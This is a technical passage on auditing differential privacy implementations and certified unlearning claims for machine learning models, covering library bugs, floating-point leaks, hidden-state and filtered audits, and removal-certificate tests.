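In both cases above, the developers had departed from the proof on purpose or by convention. Ordinary programming errors can do more damage. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the open-source code of a training method whose developers claimed 98% accuracy on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.21. The auditors trained 100,000 models with a planted example and 100,000 without it. Their attack detected the example in 4.922% of the runs that included it and raised a false alarm in 0.174% of the others.

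This attack detected the example 5% of the time, but an epsilon of 0.21 allows a detection rate of only about 0.22% at the attack's false alarm rate. The measured lower bound on epsilon was 2.79, at a confidence of 99.99999999%. The code added too little noise because it had miscalculated the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change a result before noise is added. Scaling the noise to the correct sensitivity fixes the error but makes the model less accurate.

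*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only two runs, which is useful because few developers can train 200,000 models to find a bug. The first run uses one dataset and records every call to a noise routine, including the input, the declared sensitivity, the output and the state of the random number generator. The second run uses a neighbouring dataset, but each noise routine returns the output recorded in the first run. Since the noisy results are identical, everything the program calculates from them should be identical too. If a setting or a branch of the program differs, private data have reached it without passing through a noise routine. The test also checks that the inputs to each noise routine differ between runs by no more than the declared sensitivity.

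Suppose a program counts its records, doubles the count and adds noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1. With three records the input to the noise routine is 6, and with four it is 8. The difference of 2 is larger than the assumed sensitivity, which exposes the bug and shows which call is at fault. For unchecked custom noise routines, the auditor can also run each routine many times on its two recorded inputs and estimate its privacy loss. Testing a routine that outputs one number takes far fewer samples than testing a whole trained model.

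Cebere and colleagues applied this method to 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. They stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more. The table describes the main violations.

| Library and algorithm | What the proof needs | What the code did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK, covariance | Values within declared limits | Clipped the data, then used the unclipped copy | Use the clipped copy |
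| Diffprivlib, linear regression | Sensitivity based on the larger of a feature's two squared limits | Used the lower limit twice, giving 0 instead of 100 for a feature between 0 and 10 | Use both limits |
| Private-PGM, JAM | Allowance for a score that can change by 4 | Assumed a smaller change | Set the sensitivity to 4, as in the original research code |
| Synthcity, PrivBayes | Noise under every setting | Added none when one setting equalled the number of features | Correct the formula or reject that setting |
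| MOSTLY AI, numeric columns | An epsilon that counts every private step | Could run two steps and count one, so the real cost was twice the reported epsilon | Count both steps |
| Diffprivlib, logistic regression | Possible labels fixed in advance | Read the labels from the private data | Ask the user for the labels |
| Opacus, DP-SGD | An expected batch size that doesn't depend on private data | Calculated it from the number of records | Ask the user for the size |

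Most of these results show that the code breaks a condition of the proof, but they don't measure epsilon. How much an attacker could learn depends on the data. In Synthcity, the noise can disappear completely, and then no finite epsilon holds. A program that reads its list of labels from the data may reveal only that someone in the dataset has a rare label. Cebere and colleagues also list a fault in SmartNoise SQL that made its privacy calculation too conservative, which reduces accuracy but leaks nothing.

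Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test covers one pair of datasets and one path through the program, and developers must mark by hand which settings should stay constant. It found nothing wrong in several libraries, including TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy. Erb and Fitzsimons say in *Research post*, a blog article about the audit, that a user had reported the Opacus problem more than two years earlier and that it was still unpatched when they wrote. They also say that several of the libraries have agreed to include the test in their routine checks.

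### Noise with missing values

The record-and-replay test assumes that standard noise routines are correct, so it can't detect errors in how a computer represents the noise. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and so lie closer together near zero. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that rounding to these numbers can reveal the answer that the noise should hide.

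An example using decimal numbers with three significant digits shows how. Suppose the true answer is 0 or 1, depending on one person's record, and the program adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4. If the answer is 0, noise of 0.0123 gives an output of 0.0123. If the answer is 1, a small positive output needs noise just above −1, such as −0.988 or −0.987. Numbers with three significant digits are 0.001 apart in that range, so the output can be 0.012 or 0.013 but never 0.0123, and anyone who sees 0.0123 knows the answer was 0.

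If the noise routine can produce every three-digit number, then when the answer is 0, about 0.9% of outputs are numbers between 0 and 0.1 that could not occur if the answer were 1. The true delta is therefore at least 0.009 for any epsilon, while a developer might claim 0.00001. Computers normally keep about 16 digits, but the spacing between numbers changes in the same way. An attack that only checks whether the output is above a threshold would miss this leak because it ignores the last digits.

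Mironov's fix rounds the noisy answer to a coarse grid, so that the last digits carry no information, and accounts for a slightly larger epsilon. Another approach rounds the answer to a grid first, then adds noise in whole grid steps. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020) gives a way to sample such noise exactly.

The special floating-point values infinity and "not a number" (NaN), which marks an undefined result, cause a simpler problem. Any comparison with NaN is false, so a clipping routine that checks whether a value is above the limit lets NaN through. The released result can then become NaN as well, which can make a single record's presence obvious. Cebere and colleagues found that only Google's differential privacy library handled such inputs correctly throughout. Developers can prevent the problem by replacing or discarding these values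 before any other calculation.

### After a violation

When a measured bound is above the claimed epsilon, the auditor and the developer should work through four steps.

1. **Reproduce it.** Repeat the audit on new runs, with the attack and threshold fixed beforehand, and check that it uses the developer's delta and neighbouring rule. The CIFAR-10 result of 6.39 against 6.24 needs this check before anyone draws a conclusion from it.
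2. **Isolate the component.** Test the clipping, the noise and the sampling separately, and compare the spread of the noise for N and N + 1 records to check the averaging. For errors elsewhere in the program, record and replay shows which call is at fault.
3. **Correct the code or the accounting.** New code protects only models trained with it. A model that is already public leaks as much as before, so the developer has to publish a higher epsilon for it or withdraw it, and withdrawal doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded.
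4. **Audit again.** Use the attack that exposed the fault, because a weaker one may pass both versions. In the shuffling audit, the attacker who could insert only the target's gradient would have approved the faulty sampling. The developer should then keep the test and run it whenever the code changes, since the JAM bug appears to have entered when developers moved correct research code into a new package.

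## Measured leakage far below the claimed value

If an audit measures an epsilon of 0.5 against a claimed 10, either the system leaks much less than its proof allows or the attack was weak. The first is plausible because most developers hide the intermediate models that the standard proof treats as public. If hiding them reduced the leakage, developers could add less noise and still promise the same epsilon.

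### Why hiding the earlier models helps with convex losses

For some losses, it does reduce the leakage. Suppose a canary takes part only in the first step, and the other examples have the same gradients whatever the parameters are, as with a linear loss. The canary shifts the sum of gradients by C. Each later step adds fresh noise with standard deviation σC but no new trace of the canary, so after T steps the shift is still C while the noise has a standard deviation of σC√T. The leakage of the final model is then

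μ = 1/(σ√T).

With σ = 4, μ is 0.25 after one step and 0.05 after 25 steps. At a delta of 0.00001, epsilon falls from about 0.93 to 0.16. For an attacker who saw the first model, epsilon would stay at 0.93 however long training continued.

Convexity extends this argument to gradients that change with the parameters. A convex loss surface is shaped like a bowl. If it is also smooth and the steps are small enough, a gradient step on the same examples never moves two models further apart, so the canary's shift can't grow while the noise builds up. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) summarises theorems of this kind. One from 2018 covers a single pass through the data with a smooth convex loss. Later theorems allow many passes but require strong convexity, which means the bowl curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

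Neural networks have loss surfaces with ridges and separate valleys. Two models that differ very slightly can lie on opposite sides of a ridge, and the next gradient steps then drive them apart. The canary's shift can grow faster than the noise, and the convex proof can't bound that growth. The standard proof treats everything after the canary's step as post-processing, which can't add leakage, but the proof doesn't account for any leakage that the later steps remove. A 2023 result covers nonconvex losses if the trainer keeps the parameters within a bounded region or shrinks them strongly enough at each step. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) consider those conditions unrealistic for large networks.

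### A loss that stores the evidence from every step

Annamalai gave a counterexample showing that lower leakage cannot be proved for every loss. The model has one parameter, and its gradients store a running total of the evidence about the target record in the parameter's higher digits. Suppose that σ is 1, the sampling rate is 0.1 and the parameter is 231.4. The gradient function rounds the parameter to 230 to get the total so far, and uses the remaining 1.4 as the newest noisy observation. That observation's log-likelihood ratio is about 0.136. The function rounds this up to 0.14, multiplies it by 1,000 and adds the result, 140, to the total. It also removes the 1.4, so the next parameter is 370 plus a fresh observation.

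Clipping would normally prevent such large jumps. Annamalai avoids the limit with a dataset of 10 billion zeros, so each sampled example contributes only a tiny part of the change. The final parameter then holds nearly the same total an attacker would calculate from all the models.

In simulations with 5,000 runs of each kind, the measured epsilon matched claimed values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. Annamalai did not calculate confidence limits, so these measurements are estimates rather than lower bounds, but the argument depends mainly on the construction. The argument does not show whether the losses people use in practice for neural networks behave this way.

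### When the canary misses some steps

Cebere and colleagues tested ordinary networks with an attacker who sees only the starting and final parameters. Before training, the attacker chooses a gradient of length C in one coordinate, and after training measures how far that coordinate moved. Most earlier attacks on the final model relied on the loss of a planted image, whose gradient may be shorter than C.

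They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 for 250 steps with σ = 4. If the canary is included in every step, its shifts add up to 250C, while the noise has a standard deviation of 4C√250. μ is then about 3.95, the same value the standard proof gives for all the steps together, and epsilon is about 24. Their plotted results match the proof, so hiding the earlier models doesn't protect a record that is included in every step.

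Other examples hardly interfere because their gradients are spread over at least 62,000 parameters. In a network with only 68 parameters, a randomly chosen coordinate did not give a tight audit. To get one, the attacker had to first simulate training and pick the coordinate that the other examples moved least.

When Cebere and colleagues inserted the canary only every fifth or every 25th step, the measured epsilon fell below the claimed value, and it fell further at the longer interval. They had lengthened the training to 1,250 and 6,250 steps, so the canary still took part 250 times and the claimed epsilon stayed at about 24. Part of this gap is unavoidable for this attack. If the other gradients did not react to the canary at all, the noise from the added steps alone would reduce μ to 1.77 and 0.79, and epsilon to about 8.6 and 3.3. A stronger attacker would have to make the other examples'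 gradients carry the canary's influence into later steps.

Cebere and colleagues also let the attacker design the loss surface. The canary enters only the first of 25 steps. In every later step, the other gradients are as large as clipping allows, and their direction depends on whether the parameter is above or below C/2. With a batch size of 16, this closed the gap at every noise level they tried. With smaller batches and a lot of noise, a gap remained, and the leakage levelled off above zero instead of falling toward zero as it does with a convex loss. Hiding the earlier models may therefore give some protection in that case, but the experiment can't prove it, because a better surface might leak more.

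These audits used both statistical shortcuts described earlier, the Gaussian curve and a threshold chosen on the test scores. Cebere and colleagues defend the second by arguing that differential privacy holds against any classifier. That is true, but it does not correct the confidence limit. The result for a canary in every step is still convincing because the formula predicts it independently.

### Worst-case starting weights

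An outsider normally can't insert gradients, so Annamalai and De Cristofaro planted a blank image as a canary and measured its loss under the final model. To get worst-case starting weights, they first trained the network without privacy on separate data of the same kind. The network then already fits the ordinary examples well, so their gradients are small and the canary's stands out. On MNIST, five epochs of this preparation reduced the average clipped gradient from 1.00 to 0.51 and raised the measured epsilon from 3.41 to 6.48, at a claimed epsilon of 10.

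The table compares these results with Annamalai's constructed loss. In every row the attacker uses only the final model.

| Audit | Claimed 1 | Claimed 2 | Claimed 4 | Claimed 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed loss | about 1 | about 2 | about 4 | about 10 |
| MNIST, random starting weights | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 3.41 |
| MNIST, worst-case starting weights | 0.08 | 0.54 | 1.89 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10, random starting weights | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
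| CIFAR-10, worst-case starting weights | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 4.96 |

The measured leakage of 0.69 on CIFAR-10 could easily have looked like strong protection, but starting training from different initial parameters raised it sevenfold. Hiding the earlier models from the attacker is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used the full dataset at every step, so the canary was always included, and an attacker who could insert gradients should measure close to the claimed 10 even without seeing those models. The gap leaves it uncertain how much a real image can leak.

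The low figures at a claimed epsilon of 1 provide almost no evidence about protection. That epsilon corresponds to a μ of about 0.27, at which even the best attack is wrong about 45% of the time. With 100 runs of each kind, the confidence limits would usually reduce that attack's lower bound on epsilon to zero.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro also trained only the last layer of a network privately. This is equivalent to logistic regression, which has a convex loss, yet at a claimed epsilon of 10 they measured 9.33 (their introduction gives 8.30). The convex theorems don't rule this out, because there were no steps without the canary in which noise could build up.

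### A filter that lowers the measured bound

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues proposed that developers deliberately reduce the measured lower bound while keeping the proved epsilon and the accuracy unchanged. Their method adds a filter to DP-SGD that scores each training example by the largest coordinate of its gradient and, after every epoch, permanently drops the five highest-scoring examples in each class. Over 100 epochs, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

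A filter that looks at private data could easily break the guarantee. Modi and colleagues avoid this by scoring each example using only that example and the privately trained model. Suppose one dataset has scores of 9, 5, 3 and 1, and its neighbour has an extra example with a score of 7. Dropping the two highest scores leaves 3 and 1 in the first dataset and 5, 3 and 1 in the second. They still differ by one record, so the usual accounting for the next steps still applies. If the score depended on the dataset's average gradient, one extra record could change every example's score, and the filtered datasets might differ in many records.

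At a claimed epsilon of 10, the filter had these effects:

| Data and canary | Models trained | Measured without filter | Measured with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, blank image | 400 | 3.71 | 0 |
| MNIST, blank image | 1,000 | 4.01 | 0.09 |
| MNIST, mislabelled image | 400 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, image along the direction of least variance | 400 | 2.93 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, mislabelled image | 400 | 0.47 | 0 |

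Test accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.64% to 97.89%. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 combinations of data, network and claimed epsilon. In the other, a model trained on shopping records lost 4.6 points.

The table's figures were calculated with the same two shortcuts, so the drops look larger than the evidence warrants. With the direct formula and a threshold chosen on separate models, the unfiltered MNIST audit with 400 models gave only 0.07 to 0.67, depending on how Modi and colleagues split the models. The 1,000-model result falls from 4.01 to 0.89, and the filter lowers that to 0. The filter clearly makes these canaries harder to detect, but the valid bounds start below 1, so they cannot fall far.

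### Protected data or missing canaries

A favourable reading is that the filter removes the records a network would otherwise memorise, and that the rest were never at much risk. The filter's success against a label-only attack supports this. HAMP, an earlier defence without a formal guarantee, hides how confident a model is in its answers. Aerni and colleagues broke it in 2024 using only the predicted labels for shifted and flipped copies of an image. When Modi and colleagues repeated that attack on HAMP, it detected 28.5% of the planted images at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.95% against their filter. This suggests that the filter reduced what the network learned about the planted images, rather than just hiding it.

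The less favourable reading is that the filter has removed the audit's canaries. Auditors plant outliers because they are easy to detect, and the filter drops outliers for much the same reason. Once a canary has been removed, the model's loss on it is little evidence of how exposed the remaining records are. Those records could even become more exposed, because removing the most vulnerable layer of records can uncover another. Carlini and colleagues named this the "privacy onion effect" in 2022.

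Modi and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing the losses of ordinary MNIST records across 1,000 models. No ordinary record gave a bound anywhere near the canary's original one. But as they describe the experiment, only the blank canary was included in some training runs and left out of others. The ordinary records were in every training set, so their losses could only be used to infer whether the canary was present, not whether the records themselves were. Auditing an ordinary record would require leaving it out of some of the runs.

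They also tried to defeat their own filter. They optimised an image to keep its gradient below the cut-off, but the filter still dropped it within about 17 of the 100 epochs. Attackers who could insert gradients did much better. In one test, 500 canary gradients pointed in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones pointed in the opposite direction, so the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the larger gradients and exposed the others, which raised the measured epsilon from 4.43 to 27.26. This shows that filtering can increase leakage, but the figure is for 1,100 records changing together, so it doesn't contradict a claimed epsilon of 10 for one record. Attempts to produce the same effect with actual inputs failed.

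Some of the outliers are also legitimate data. In a version of MNIST where colour marked a minority in each class, the filter removed every minority example when they made up 0.5% of the class. When they made up 25%, it removed 3% to 4% of them, compared with about 1% of the majority. The filter may protect unusual people's records, but only by preventing the model from learning from them.

Modi and colleagues reply that their metric is not a formal guarantee and describe it as a "moving target" that will rise as attacks improve. They argue that either the filtered training leaks less than the theory predicts or current audits miss some of the leakage, and that researchers should find out which. This is a reasonable argument for using the metric as a research goal, but it doesn't justify telling the people in a dataset that their epsilon is near zero, because the proved value is still 10.

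They also acknowledge earlier warnings from Song and Mittal, Carlini and colleagues, and Aerni and colleagues that empirical privacy tests can mislead. Averages are especially likely to do so. If a model completely exposed 10 records out of 10,000 and revealed nothing about the others, an attack on all of them would be right 50.05% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Planted canaries are meant to represent the exposed records, but they no longer do if the defence detects them.

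### Testing the audit itself

An auditor can investigate a low result by testing the audit on systems whose true epsilon is known. The simplest is a program that adds Gaussian noise to one number. With a μ of 2, its true epsilon is 10 at a delta of 0.00001. With 200 runs of each kind, as in most of the filter experiments, the best possible attack would typically give a bound of about 7.4 using the Gaussian curve and about 2 using the direct formula. If the audit gives a much lower bound than the method it uses should, there is a mistake in the scoring or the statistics. The bound of 2 also shows that even a perfect attack would look weak with the direct formula at this sample size. Annamalai's constructed loss can serve the same purpose for final-model audits, since its true epsilon is close to the claimed value.

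Recovering a known epsilon from a simple program doesn't show that the attack works on a real network, so the next test is to plant a bug in the network's training. Halving the noise works well because its effect is easy to calculate. With full batches, it doubles μ, which raises a true epsilon of 4 to about 9.1. Judging by Annamalai and De Cristofaro's figures, their attack with worst-case starting weights would then measure an epsilon between 5 and 6 on MNIST and a little over 4 on CIFAR-10. It would probably catch the bug on MNIST and might catch it on CIFAR-10. With random starting weights, it would probably miss the bug on both.

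For the filter, removing the noise altogether is the most informative bug. Modi and colleagues came close to this test in the label-only experiment, which they ran without private training. The model had no formal guarantee, yet the attack found only 0.95% of the canaries. A low result from that attack therefore can't show whether the noise in a filtered system is working.

The auditor should then strengthen the attacker one ability at a time and keep everything else fixed. *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2024) changed only the image on which the attacker measures the loss. The planted image was still blank, but the attacker measured the loss on a different image, optimised to separate models trained with the blank image from models trained without it. At a claimed epsilon of 10 on MNIST, the lower bound rose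 from 4.385 to 4.914. The same audit could next let the attacker choose worst-case starting weights, then insert gradients, then see every training step. If the bound jumps after one of these changes, the lack of that ability was keeping the earlier result low.

If there is a filter, the auditor should also record when the filter drops each canary and try canaries that it is likely to keep. The default score depends only on a gradient's largest coordinate, so it might well miss a gradient of full length C spread over thousands of coordinates. Cebere and colleagues tried gradients in random directions against the final model of a small unfiltered network. These worked better than measuring the loss, but not as well as gradients along a single coordinate.

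More trials can then show whether the sample size was limiting the bound, apart from the cap it sets on a perfect attack. If the bound keeps rising with more trials, the original audit was too small. Going from 400 to 1,000 models raised the unfiltered MNIST result only from 3.71 to 4.01 and the filtered one from 0 to 0.09, so more trials of the same attack would probably not have changed either result much.

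If the audit recovers most of a known epsilon, finds the planted bug, and gives nearly the same low bound with stronger attackers and more runs, the auditor can say that it found no other fault as large as the planted one and probably would have if there were one. A persistent gap between the measured bound and the claimed value would also be a good reason to look for a tighter proof. But the true epsilon could still lie anywhere in that gap, so the developer should not reduce the noise based on the audit.

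## Auditing certificates that training data has been removed

A company that deletes someone's photographs from its servers may still have a model trained on them. Retraining without the photographs would solve this, but it takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Certified unlearning uses less computation by altering the finished model, and it comes with a proof that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model that never used the deleted data. The proof gives an epsilon and a delta, so an auditor can test it much like a privacy claim.

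### What the certificate promises

Call the deleted records F (the forget set) and the remaining records R (the retained set). Let U be training on everything followed by removal, and let A be a reference procedure that only uses R, such as retraining. The removal is certified at (ε, δ) if, for every R and F and every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(R, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with U and A swapped.

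A differentially private model already meets the removal guarantee for one deleted record without any removal step, but its guarantee weakens as more records are deleted. A removal certificate gives a single epsilon for the whole forget set. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Private training never passed 20% accuracy, even at an epsilon of 50, while the paper's removal method reached 60% at an epsilon of 1.

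### Why most proofs need a convex loss

A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, and deleting a few records moves it by a small, provably bounded distance. The removal procedure estimates the new minimum with one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature (Hessian) of the loss. It then adds enough Gaussian noise to hide the remaining error. A neural network's loss has many minima, so retraining may end up in a different one. The Newton step can also be very large where the loss is nearly flat.

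The Hessian-based method of Zhang and colleagues deals with this by keeping the weights within a distance C of zero and adding a regulariser λ to the curvature. Their basic theorem bounds the distance between the estimate and the retrained model by

2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min),

where M limits how fast the curvature changes and λ_min is the smallest curvature. Without convexity λ_min can be negative, and then the bound is always above 2C. But any two models within C of zero are at most 2C apart anyway, so the proof would give no worse a bound if the removal step did nothing. On a CIFAR-10 network with C = 20, the lowest bound they calculated was 43.8.

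They added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 to that network. With this noise, the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives an epsilon of roughly a billion for a distance of 43.8. Zhang and colleagues report an epsilon between 100 and 5,000 at a delta between 0.1 and 1, and a delta of 1 allows any leak. They acknowledge that the calculated level can be imprecise because they chose constants such as M by hand.

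### Two proofs for nonconvex losses

Koloskova and colleagues fine-tune the model on the retained data with clipping and noise. In one version, they first shrink the weights to length C₀ if they are longer, then clip every gradient to length C₁. Two models that start at most 2C₀ apart can move apart by at most 2γC₁ per step, where γ is the learning rate, whatever the shape of the loss. Meanwhile the noise accumulates. Without regularisation, T steps satisfy the certificate if the noise in each step has standard deviation

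σ = 3√(ln(1/δ)) · (C₀ + γC₁T) / (ε√T).

With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and γ = 0.01, spreading the noise over 200 steps instead of one reduces σ about sevenfold. Using more than 200 steps increases σ again, because the gradients have more time to drive the models apart.

The second version, model clipping, shrinks the weights themselves to a small radius at every step before adding noise. Each step then multiplies delta by a factor below 1.

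Both versions badly damage the model. In one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy steps, and ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data then restored it. Each version needed 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy, while retraining needed 18. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) addresses this loss of accuracy.

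*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) returns to a checkpoint saved K steps before the end of training, takes K steps on the retained data and adds Gaussian noise. If K covers all of training, this is retraining and needs no noise. Otherwise, the checkpoint has already moved away from the path that retraining would have taken. To bound that distance, the proof assumes that the gradients' length and rate of change are limited, and that training uses the full dataset at every step. The bound can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

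Mu and Klabjan estimated both limits by sampling and used large batches instead of the full dataset in their experiments, so their models don't strictly satisfy the theorem.

### How the July 2026 audit works

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested these methods in a game where the attacker guesses which records a model has been made to forget. For the methods without a valid certificate on CIFAR-100, it runs as follows:

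1. Set aside 4,500 training images as candidates for forgetting, and keep 40,500 as the retained set.
2. Pick a random half of the candidates, train on them together with the retained set, then run the removal procedure on that half.
3. Score each candidate by the final model's confidence in its correct label. From 50 calibration runs, the attacker has learned how each image's score is distributed when the model has forgotten it and when the model never saw it.
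4. Guess "forgotten" for 1,500 images and "never seen" for another 1,500, and abstain on the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten fresh runs and convert the average number of correct guesses into a bound on epsilon, at 95% confidence.

The retained set is the same whichever half the auditor picks, so after perfect removal the model would hold no information about that choice. The attacker also knows the starting weights and the order of the data, as the certificates allow.

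### One epsilon for the whole set

A removal certificate limits what a model reveals about all 4,500 choices together, whereas epsilon in the one-run privacy audit limits what it reveals about each coin flip separately. Weak clues about thousands of images can therefore be combined to test the certificate's single epsilon.

The factor of two arises because the certificate compares a model after removal with the reference, while the audit compares models that have forgotten different subsets. Going from one such model to the reference can change a probability by a factor of e^ε, and going from the reference to the other model can change it by e^ε again. The total is e^(2ε). If there are N possible subsets, the chance of naming the right one is therefore at most

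e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + N − 1).

With six batches of images, three of them forgotten, there are N = 20 possible forgotten subsets. An attacker would guess the right one 5% of the time by chance and at most 28% of the time at an epsilon of 1. For partly correct guesses, Sarmasarkar and colleagues multiply this limit by the number of subsets that agree with the guess in as many places as the correct subset does. They then solve for the exponent and halve it to estimate epsilon.

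If we invert the paper's formula, its main bound of 142.5 corresponds to about 71% correct guesses out of 3,000 per run. In a one-run privacy audit, the same success rate would give an estimated epsilon of only about 0.9.

### Results

The table gives the measured lower bounds. In the random split, the forget set comes from all classes, while in the adversarial split it comes mostly from classes missing from the retained set. For the Shakespeare text, the network predicts the next character, and the forget set contains the lines of 33 roles.

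| Removal method | CIFAR-100, random split | CIFAR-100, adversarial split | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based step | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Raising the error on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating the two | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.42 |
| Model clipping, certified | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |
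| Rewind-to-delete, certified | small | small | not tested |

The columns aren't comparable because the attacker made only 100 guesses per run on Shakespeare and 3,000 on CIFAR-100. The Hessian-based result of 4.18 on Shakespeare corresponds to about 70% correct guesses, almost the same as on CIFAR-100.

The model's accuracy also suggests that the Hessian-based step removed little. After the step, the CIFAR-100 network classified 67% of the forgotten images correctly, but only 51% of new ones. With a random split, a network retrained without the forgotten images should do about equally well on both. Raising the noise from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the measured bound to 0.20, but accuracy on new images fell to 19%.

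Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute the information left behind to the nonconvex loss. But the theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires λ to be larger than the greatest curvature. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 200 for their CIFAR-10 network, while the audit used 0.0005. The audit therefore doesn't test the theorem, but it does show that this step can leave a lot of information behind when nobody enforces the theorem's conditions.

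### A bound measured at a delta of zero

The Hessian-based method ends by adding Gaussian noise, so even careful removal has no finite epsilon when delta is zero. A bound of 142.5 at that delta therefore doesn't by itself refute a claim with a positive delta. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried to extend their formula to positive deltas, but the extension multiplies delta by the number of possible sets of guesses. That number is about e^4475 at these settings, so the result is useless even when delta is one in 10 billion.

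The same counts can nevertheless test a claim with a positive delta. Take the event that the attacker gets at least v guesses right. For each subset, the certificate limits the probability of this event to e^ε times its probability under the reference model, plus δ. The reference model contains no information about which subset the auditor picked, so averaging over subsets gives

Pr[at least v right] ≤ e^ε · (chance of at least v right by luck) + δ.

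This needs neither the factor of two nor the multiplied delta.

Suppose a developer claimed an epsilon of 100 at a delta of 0.00001. An average of 71% over ten runs means that at least two runs were more than 65% right. Luck alone would produce a score that high in fewer than 1 in 10^55 runs, so if the claim were true, it would happen in at most about one run in 100,000. The probability of two such runs out of ten would then be below one in 200 million, and the auditor could reject the claim.

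But Zhang and colleagues made no such claim. At an epsilon of 5,000, the top of their range, even 3,000 correct guesses out of 3,000 would not exceed the limit. The audit is good evidence that the data was poorly removed, but the original certificate's guarantee was so weak that the audit does not contradict it.

### A bound near zero at a claim of 100,000

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited model clipping at claimed epsilons of 1, 10 and 100,000 and measured an epsilon of about zero each time. They grouped images into batches of 750 because noise makes single images hard to detect, and used only six batches because the attacker needed separate calibration runs for each of the 20 possible subsets. With 100 test runs, their formula gives an epsilon of at most 3.2 even if the attacker names the right subset every time, so no attack in this setup could have refuted the claims of 10 or 100,000.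 They quote a ceiling of 4.00 for ten runs, but that appears to be the figure before halving.

Large batches can also hide leakage. For the method that raises the error on the forget set, the measured bound was 90 when the attacker guessed about single images, but at most 1.29 with nine batches of 500. The auditors also deliberately ran model clipping with far too little noise for any certificate, yet guessing batch by batch measured only 0.112 after the first step. By a rough count, the network has 270,000 parameters, so the noise was only about 1% as long as the weight vector it was meant to hide.

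The removal may still have been thorough when the claimed epsilon was 100,000. Each step shrank the weights to a length of at most 0.225, then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per parameter and a total length of about 0.52. Ignoring the small gradient updates, the old weights would contribute only about 40% of the vector's length after one step and about a ten-thousandth after ten, and the procedure ran for 4,041 steps. The claimed epsilon is so large because the proof must also cover loss surfaces that would preserve the old information from step to step.

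But the measured bound was already zero after the first step. At that point, two candidate models that differed by a tenth of the permitted radius would be more than 20 standard deviations apart to an attacker who could read the weights. The certificate covers that attacker, but the audit's attacker saw only the model's predictions. The zero is therefore little evidence for or against thorough removal, and the case for thorough removal depends on the arithmetic above.

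The small bounds for rewind-to-delete are also hard to interpret, because the model may not have learned enough about the forget set to leak much. The auditors trained it on the full dataset at every step, as the theorem requires, and it was only about 4% accurate.

To see how much of the gap came from the audit, Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested convex losses and let the attacker read the weights. For linear regression with clipped weights and added noise, they measured an epsilon of 0.39 when the claimed value was 1 and 2.50 when it was 10. For a Newton step on a one-parameter cubic loss, they measured 2.33 when the claimed value was 100 and 10.20 when it was 800. These tests used the same delta as the certificate. However, they fitted normal curves to 50 models of each kind and drew their test cases from those curves, so the confidence limits ignore any error in the fit.

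A third convex test, on a logistic loss, measured zero. In that test, the distance to the retrained model was about 30,000 times smaller than the theorem's bound, so the procedure added far more noise than the data required. The near-zero result therefore probably reflects real removal. An auditor of a neural network should check the same ratio, let the attacker read the weights, and confirm that the audit detects a version with the noise turned off.

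### Weak attacks that make removal look complete

Developers usually test removal with a standard membership inference attack, and the result depends heavily on what the attacker can see. Mu and Klabjan trained a network to classify the faces of 100 celebrities as male or female, then removed some of them. They scored each attack by how often it ranks a removed image above one never used in training, where 0.5 is chance. One rival removal method stores extra statistics during training. An attack on the final model it produced scored 0.50, which looks like perfect removal, but an attack that compared the models before and after removal scored 0.85.

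That figure also needs full retraining as a baseline. The stronger attack scored 0.81 even against a fully retrained model, because the original model reveals who was in the data. Only the small excess over 0.81 could be evidence of incomplete removal.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with retraining. On CIFAR-10, their attack was 78% accurate against their method and 80% accurate against a retrained model, which they took as a sign of effective removal. Yet on the images it was meant to forget, their network scored 87.8 out of 100, compared with 88.0 before removal and 82.7 for the retrained network. The scores varied by several points between runs, but they provide little evidence that the network had forgotten anything.

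A model can also pass a test on its current outputs when the removed data is still easy to recover. In *SoK*, a survey of 187 works, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the weights of CIFAR-10 models after removal and measured how easily the forgotten class came back. Of the approximate methods they compared, only fine-tuning stayed close to the retrained model. The others suppressed the class in the model's outputs but left it easy to recover from the weights.

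## Auditing robustness certificates

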